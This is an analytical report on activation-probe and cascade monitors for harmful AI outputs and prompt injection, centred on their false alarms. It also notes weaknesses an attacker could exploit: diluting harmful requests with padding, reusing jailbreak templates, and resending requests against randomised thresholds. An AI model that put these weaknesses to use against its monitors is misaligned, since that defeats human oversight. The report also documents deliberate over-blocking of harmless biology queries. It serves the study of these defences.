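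Kelp's "anchored temporal consistency" loss trains the probe to follow the course of a typical harmful reply, which starts harmless and later turns harmful. It has three parts:

- The first ten tokens of every reply should score as harmless, and the last ten should match the reply's label.
- Each change in score between neighbouring tokens adds a penalty in proportion to its size.
- Once the harm score has risen, a further penalty discourages it from falling again. The printed formula penalises rises instead, so it fits this description only if the scores measure harmlessness.

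The penalty on changes targets isolated spikes, because a score that rises by h and falls back adds 2h to the total change, while a lasting rise adds only h. Unlike SegVar, the penalty therefore depends on the order of the scores. But the penalty is averaged over the reply, so a spike of 10 in a 1,000-token reply adds only about 0.02 before weighting.

In one test, a probe with Kelp's memory, trained with an ordinary loss on the last token, reached an F1 score of 0.84 when only the last token could trigger an alarm. Its F1 fell to 0.51 when any token could. Any text flagged at the last token is also flagged under the second rule, so the entire fall must come from false alarms. With the consistency loss, the probe's F1 was 0.83 even when any token could trigger an alarm.

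Li, Wu and colleagues don't report false positive rates, but their other results allow an estimate. Without a safeguard, 16.5% of the model's replies were harmful. If the F1 scores come from the same replies, the memory with an ordinary loss flagged between 23% and 38% of harmless replies when any token could trigger an alarm. With the complete method, 2.0% of all replies were harmful and got through, which implies that it flagged about 5% of harmless ones.

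The memory and the consistency loss depend on each other. On the same data, the loss without the memory lowered the streaming F1 from 0.50 to 0.41. On another dataset, the memory alone reached 0.90, and the loss added only two points. Neither test measures benign replies with alarming words separately, so fewer false alarms from single words may explain little of the lower false positive rate.

### Comparing whole paths of activations

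Doda tried a different kind of memory, which compares the path of activations through a prompt with typical harmful and benign paths. The method first reduces each activation to 64 numbers. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to benign ones. Each model has two hidden states, with a typical range of activations for each state and probabilities of switching between them. The score for a prompt of T tokens is

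s = [log p_harmful(path) − log p_benign(path)] / T

A positive score means that the path fits the harmful model better. Doda chose the threshold from the training prompts alone.

The trajectory model flagged 9.5% of harmless XSTest questions on Llama, 15.0% on Mistral and 6.0% on OLMo3, and caught 97–98% of jailbreaks. A probe on the last token flagged 23–36% of the same questions, and taking the probe's maximum score over all tokens flagged every one. Across the three models, the trajectory model also caught 652 of the 696 jailbreaks that the last-token probe missed.

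Dividing by T, the number of tokens, limits the effect of one word. If a word adds 12 to the difference between the log-probabilities, it raises the score of a 12-token question by 1 and that of a 120-token prompt by 0.1. But because the score is a mean, adding harmless text to a harmful request can lower its score. Doda leaves tests of jailbreaks with controlled lengths to future work.

The comparison with the maximum is also not quite fair, since only the trajectory model leaves out formatting tokens. The jailbreaks all use known templates, but Doda did not put harmless requests into the same templates. A detector could therefore catch nearly all the jailbreaks by recognising the templates alone.

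Doda presents the trajectory model as a diagnostic of what last-token probes miss, not as a detector ready for use. The experiments cover only complete prompts. A live monitor that acted on the score at every token would be using a running mean, which can cause early false alarms.

### Near-zero rates on ordinary questions

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports much lower false positive rates for SingProbe, an open-source monitor from Ant Group. The monitor flagged 0.04% of replies by the smaller of two Ling 3.0 models and 0.01% by the larger, even though it judges each reply by its highest token score.

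These replies answer mathematics problems, simple programming tasks, elementary science questions and general instructions. Few are likely to contain the names of pathogens, toxins or attack tools, and the datasets weren't designed to include such words in harmless settings. The results show that the probe seldom interrupts ordinary work, but they provide very little evidence of how it responds to alarming words.

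A comparison in the report supports this reading. Ant Group trained four probes on the larger Ling model, with the same design and data but different losses. Each flagged 0.01% of the ordinary replies, though their results differed on harder tests.

| Training loss | Ordinary replies flagged | F1 on XSTest replies | AUROC, whole replies | AUROC, single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.01% | 0.852 | 0.974 | 0.923 |
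| Softmax-weighted | 0.01% | 0.884 | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Kelp | 0.01% | 0.902 | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe | 0.01% | 0.893 | 0.989 | 0.948 |

On XSTest, the softmax-weighted loss gave a higher F1 than a plain average, which doesn't fit the idea that concentrating the loss always makes keyword errors worse. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because F1 also rises when a probe catches more harmful replies. Kelp's loss was the best at ranking whole replies and the worst at locating harmful tokens, a pattern similar to that of session labels in the Iris probe experiments.

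SingProbe's loss weights all tokens nearly equally until their predicted probabilities of harm differ enough from one another, then weights tokens by those probabilities. This is meant to keep a token that scores high by chance early in training from getting most of the weight. This loss performs only slightly better than the ordinary softmax-weighted loss, and practically no better at locating harm.

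Ant Group also tried to prevent keyword errors through its training data. One model wrote harmful prompts, and another wrote harmless prompts on similar topics with much of the same vocabulary. All four probes in the table were trained on the same data, and the report has no comparison with probes trained without these pairs, so it doesn't show whether the pairs helped.

### Benign examples that match the attacks

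Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested the effect of such examples directly in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. Kale and Vishwanath trained linear probes on six open-weight models to detect prompt injections. The probes read only the last token before the agent replies, so they don't take a maximum over tokens.

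The usual training data take their benign examples from other moments in attacked sessions, so a classifier can score well by using shortcuts instead of the content of the text. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of benign example. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also tested the probes on harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, which none of the training sets included. The table shows the median share of each kind of example that was flagged across the six models. The classifier, layer and threshold were the same throughout.

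| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Clean twins barely reduced false alarms on look-alikes, because they don't contain the misleading formatting. A benign example mainly corrects the shortcut it exposes, but some of the benefit carried over to the unfamiliar instructions, where false alarms fell from 85% to 26%.

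The complete method, which also adds attacks written as plain text, flagged 96% of plain-text attacks in applications that appeared in training, compared with 97% for the same classifier trained on the usual data.

In new applications, false alarms on clean twins fell from 39% to 6%, but detection of plain-text attacks also fell, from 89% to 58%. The probe separated formatted attacks from their clean twins only slightly better than before, with AUROC rising from 0.91 to 0.92. Much of the apparent improvement came from lower scores overall, and raising the threshold could also have reduced false alarms.

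*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) offers weaker support, from detectors that read text instead of activations. It uses NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words common in injection attacks. Raising the threshold until the detectors flagged about 5% of these prompts greatly reduced their ability to catch attacks. When trained with examples from the collection, the system flagged none of 113 held-out prompts and had an F1 score of 0.45. Without them, it flagged six and had an F1 score of 0.04. The held-out prompts came from the same collection as the training examples, so the test doesn't show how well the benefit transfers to other vocabulary.

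In June 2026, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported a more dramatic result. 150 varied benign examples reduced a probe's false positive rate on unfamiliar harmless prompts from 80% to 0% on a Gemma model and from 100% to 1% on a Qwen model. In November, Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. Even if the results had held up, they would apply to probes that initially flagged most or all unfamiliar harmless prompts, a much broader failure than sensitivity to alarming words.

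### Weighing the remedies

Changing the pooling is the easiest remedy, since a developer can reuse the existing labels and activations and only has to retrain a small probe. Matched benign examples take somewhat more work but need little labelling, because their writers already intend them to be harmless. Kale and Vishwanath drew their training look-alikes from just 40 harmless sentences. For weapons monitoring, an expert would still need to check that supposedly harmless questions about pathogens are harmless.

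Chunk labels take far more work to produce. The Iris probe needed about a million, each based on several calls to a language model. Training data from the right setting also helped. Training on synthetic sessions alone gave a score of 0.698 on real and purchased sessions, while a mixed training set of about the same size gave 0.836. Labels for single tokens aren't necessarily better than labels for chunks. Ant Group found many errors in the token labels that Li, Sheng and colleagues had used for their text monitor, partly because a word's harmfulness depends on its context.

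If a developer can collect only a limited amount of new data, benign examples may be more useful. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that probes could learn from very few positive examples when negative ones were plentiful. However, one of its tasks was spam detection, which is much easier than telling a virologist from an attacker, and the study used only one layer per model.

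The evidence on hard negatives is also strongest for matched benign examples, because Kale and Vishwanath changed only the training data and measured false alarms at a fixed threshold. SC-TopK showed only a small AUROC gain on innocent prompts with alarming terms, and the Iris probe's memory brought no clear benefit on harmless security requests. But the injection probes read a single position, so the size of their improvement may not carry over to a monitor that can raise an alarm at any token.

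Matched benign examples should work particularly well with a loss that concentrates on the highest scores. In text A, the benign text with one high token, a loss on the maximum pushes that token down by 0.998, while a loss on the mean pushes it down by 0.00012, about 8,000 times less. Concentrating the loss lets a word acquire a high score from harmful examples, but it also makes each matched benign example very effective at lowering that score. A developer who switches to a mean to reduce keyword alarms would lose most of that correction.

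## Sending flagged text to a second classifier

The remedies so far are meant to reduce the number of false alarms from the probe. A cascade instead reduces the harm each one does. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger, slower classifier instead of stopping the reply. If the larger classifier finds nothing wrong, the user still gets the answer. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a response may take longer when an extra automated check runs, then continue if the system can provide it safely.

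Because an alarm no longer causes a refusal, the probe's threshold can be much lower. Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade with a small language model in place of the probe. They set the small model's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data, which sent about 10% of all traffic to the larger classifier.

### How the final score works

In their final system, a linear probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply. If the score crosses the escalation threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the request and the reply together. The system then combines the two logits:

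z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If this score is high enough, the system refuses.

The probe therefore still influences the decision after it has escalated an exchange. The paper doesn't give the refusal threshold, so assume it is 0. Suppose a novelist's invented disease names raise the probe's logit to 3. If the classifier's logit is −5, the final score is −0.6 and the reply continues. If the classifier's logit is −3, the final score is 0.3 and the system refuses, although the classifier's logit alone corresponds to a probability of harm below 5%.

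With a refusal threshold of 0, the classifier's logit has to be below −1.22 times the probe's logit to prevent a refusal. If the probe's logit is 6, the classifier's must be below −7.3, which corresponds to a probability of harm under 0.07%. A word that sends the probe's score very high can therefore cause a refusal even when the classifier scores the text as harmless. How often this happens depends on the actual threshold and on how large each detector's logits usually are. If the classifier's logits tend to be larger, it can have more influence than the probe despite its lower weight.

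Cunningham and colleagues kept the probe in the final score because this stopped more attacks. The probe combined with the Haiku classifier let through fewer of the jailbreak attempts from their smoothing tests than either did alone, and fewer than two external classifiers combined, when every system had the same refusal rate. They chose the weights using the same attacks, which favours the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones.

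This comparison doesn't show how the probe's share of the final score affects scientists and novelists. A developer worried mainly about keyword alarms could let the classifier alone decide on exchanges the probe escalates, but would probably miss more attacks.

The cascade also can't catch an attack that the probe never escalates. If the probe escalates 95% of attacks and the final score catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5% of all attacks.

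### What happens to a million exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues measured the earlier rates (about 5.5% of exchanges escalated and 0.05% flagged for refusal) in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, which scored live traffic but didn't act on the results. For 1,000,000 exchanges, these rates give the following numbers.

| Outcome | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Allowed without the classifier | 945,000 |
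| Sent to the classifier, then allowed | 54,500 |
| Flagged for refusal | 500 |

The system would allow about 99% of the escalated exchanges. If it refused everything the probe flagged, it would refuse 110 times as many exchanges, though no developer would set the threshold that low for a probe working alone.

The traffic had no labels, so the number of harmful exchanges among the 500 flagged is unknown. If 100 in a million were harmful, as in the earlier example, and the system caught them all, the other 400 would be false alarms, an FPR of 0.04%. If none were harmful, the FPR would be 0.05%. Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates differ little as long as attacks are rare.

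Anthropic also describes the result as an 87% drop from its original classifier system, which had a published rate of 0.38%. But the version of the older system that Cunningham and colleagues built themselves refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is about 32%.

The cascade without a probe refused 0.036% of exchanges, or 360 in a million, compared with 500 in a million for the system with the probe. The two systems handled different traffic, so the probe may not have caused the extra refusals, but these figures give no evidence that adding it reduced refusals. The clear benefit was that the system with the probe needed about an eighth of the computation.

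The evidence that the new system was harder to break is weaker. People paid to attack it found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the older cascade, which had no probe. At the older cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average in as many attempts, so the difference could easily be chance.

The low refusal rate also doesn't show how selective the probe is. If 5% of traffic were about biology, the probe could act as a topic filter, escalating every biology exchange, and still stay within its 5.5% escalation rate. OpenAI uses such a filter deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first tier of OpenAI's GPT-5 safeguard is a fast classifier that determines only whether content is related to biology. A filter like this is supposed to flag a harmless question about Ebola, so avoiding a false refusal depends entirely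 on the next stage.

### Deferring only uncertain cases

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score, τ₁ and τ₂, and a prompted language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- At or below τ₁, the system raises no alarm.
- Between τ₁ and τ₂, Flash decides alone.
- At or above τ₂, the system raises an alarm without running Flash.

This saves computation on clear attacks as well as on clearly harmless prompts. But a benign prompt with a very high probe score never reaches the more capable model, whereas Anthropic's system would send it to its classifier. If the cascade is mainly meant to correct keyword alarms, τ₂ should be very high, or the system should have no upper threshold.

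To find the best thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by imagining that Flash classifies every prompt. They then hand prompts over to the probe from both ends of its score range, treating the lowest-scoring prompts as benign and the highest-scoring ones as attacks. Each handover saves one call to Flash and changes the total error by

error if the probe decides − error if Flash decides

The change is negative when the probe is right and Flash is wrong. Handovers at one end don't affect those at the other, so the method can calculate the error curve for each end separately, then combine the two curves to find the lowest error available for each number of calls saved.

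Some points on this curve require the system to choose randomly between two pairs of thresholds. An attacker could exploit this by resending a request until it gets through. The point with the lowest error needs no randomness.

The selected probe alone had a weighted test error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, so the probe was more accurate than Flash on some prompts.

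The paper gives two figures for the share of prompts the best cascade sends to Flash, 8% and about 3%. Both are higher than the roughly 2% that a fiftieth of the cost would imply if every prompt cost the same. The cost figure may describe a different pair of thresholds, or the prompts sent to Flash may be shorter than average.

The cascade's advantage over Flash is also uncertain, because most of the 95% confidence intervals overlap. A probe's interval shows how much the error might change if researchers trained probes with another 100 seeds and chose the best, whereas Flash's interval reflects only the limited size of the test set.

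Kramár and colleagues estimate the cascade's interval by treating its error as a mixture of the two detectors' errors. With 8% of prompts going to Flash, the mixture would be

0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%

This is worse than Flash alone. The formula describes a system that sends random prompts to Flash, but a cascade helps by choosing which ones to send, so the interval is only a rough guide. The cost curve also comes from trying different thresholds on the test data, which can make the best cascade look slightly better than it would on new prompts. Kramár and colleagues don't consider this a problem because they vary only one parameter.

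The weighted error is a poor measure of keyword alarms because it gives very little weight to false alarms on hard negatives. The validation set contains no hard negatives, so a developer who chose τ₂ on similar data could easily set it too low for harmless security questions.

### When both detectors make the same mistake

Suppose the classifier alone decides what happens to text that the probe has flagged. The share of benign texts that the system wrongly blocks is then

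share the probe flags × share of those that the classifier also flags

A classifier with a low overall false positive rate can still wrongly flag many of the benign texts the probe sends it, because these are the benign texts that look most harmful. Neither paper reports how often the classifier repeats the probe's false alarms.

The Gemini results give a range for the false alarm rate of the two stages combined. On short harmless security prompts, the selected probe flagged 6.7% and Flash flagged 14.1%. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag 0.95% of the prompts, so the second stage would remove 86% of the probe's false alarms. If Flash flagged every prompt the probe flagged, the rate would stay at 6.7%.

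Even a moderate correlation makes a large difference. With p and q as the two false positive rates and ρ as the correlation between the mistakes, the share that both detectors flag is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

At a ρ of 0.3, this is 3.6%, so more than half of the probe's false alarms would remain.

Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. Rankings of jailbreak attempts by their probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than rankings by two external classifiers. This supports combining a probe with a classifier to catch attacks. But the test covered only attempts to obtain harmful information, so it doesn't show whether the detectors also rank innocent questions differently.

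The probe and the external classifiers could be more strongly correlated on harmless text that contains alarming words. They learned from the same kind of synthetic data, so they could all have learned to treat pathogen names as a sign of harm. The fine-tuned classifier that He and colleagues tested also did worse on innocent prompts with alarming terms, so using the text instead of activations doesn't by itself prevent keyword errors.

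Still, the Haiku classifier should correct some of the probe's false alarms. At the same WildChat refusal rate, it flagged fewer benign scientific requests than the probe, so it must have passed some that the probe flagged. The Gemini results don't support the same inference, because Flash flagged more harmless security prompts than the selected probe did.

A second classifier is most likely to help when the text makes the innocent purpose clear and the classifier has learned to take that purpose into account. The novelist's request, for example, explains that the diseases are fictional. A classifier that reads the whole exchange can use that explanation even if the probe's score came mostly from the disease names. A second classifier is less likely to help if the person gives no reason for asking, or if the classifier's rules block the whole subject.

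### Blocked and rerouted users in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. This also reduces the harm from false alarms, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry among the topics that trigger the switch. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, the cybersecurity safeguard is a cascade that screens the model's activations and then uses a classifier to make the final decision.

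At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that the company meant to reroute, so it is not a false positive rate. The 0.05% from the shadow deployment is a share of queries rather than sessions, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If a system flagged each exchange independently with a probability of 0.05%, about 1% of sessions with 20 exchanges would contain a flag.

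Anthropic caused some of the unwanted rerouting on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A more accurate second stage wouldn't remove these false alarms, because Anthropic has decided to accept them.

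Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in testing, which is the clearest figure on over-blocking. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define harmful and harmless requests, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In the announcement, Anthropic attributes the reduction to these changes and doesn't mention how the system combines token scores.

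Anthropic doesn't say how many of the remaining switches to the weaker model are mistakes. It still deliberately reroutes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design because the same work can be used for medicine or weapons. A virologist with a harmless research question may therefore get the weaker model even if the probe and the classifier both work as intended.
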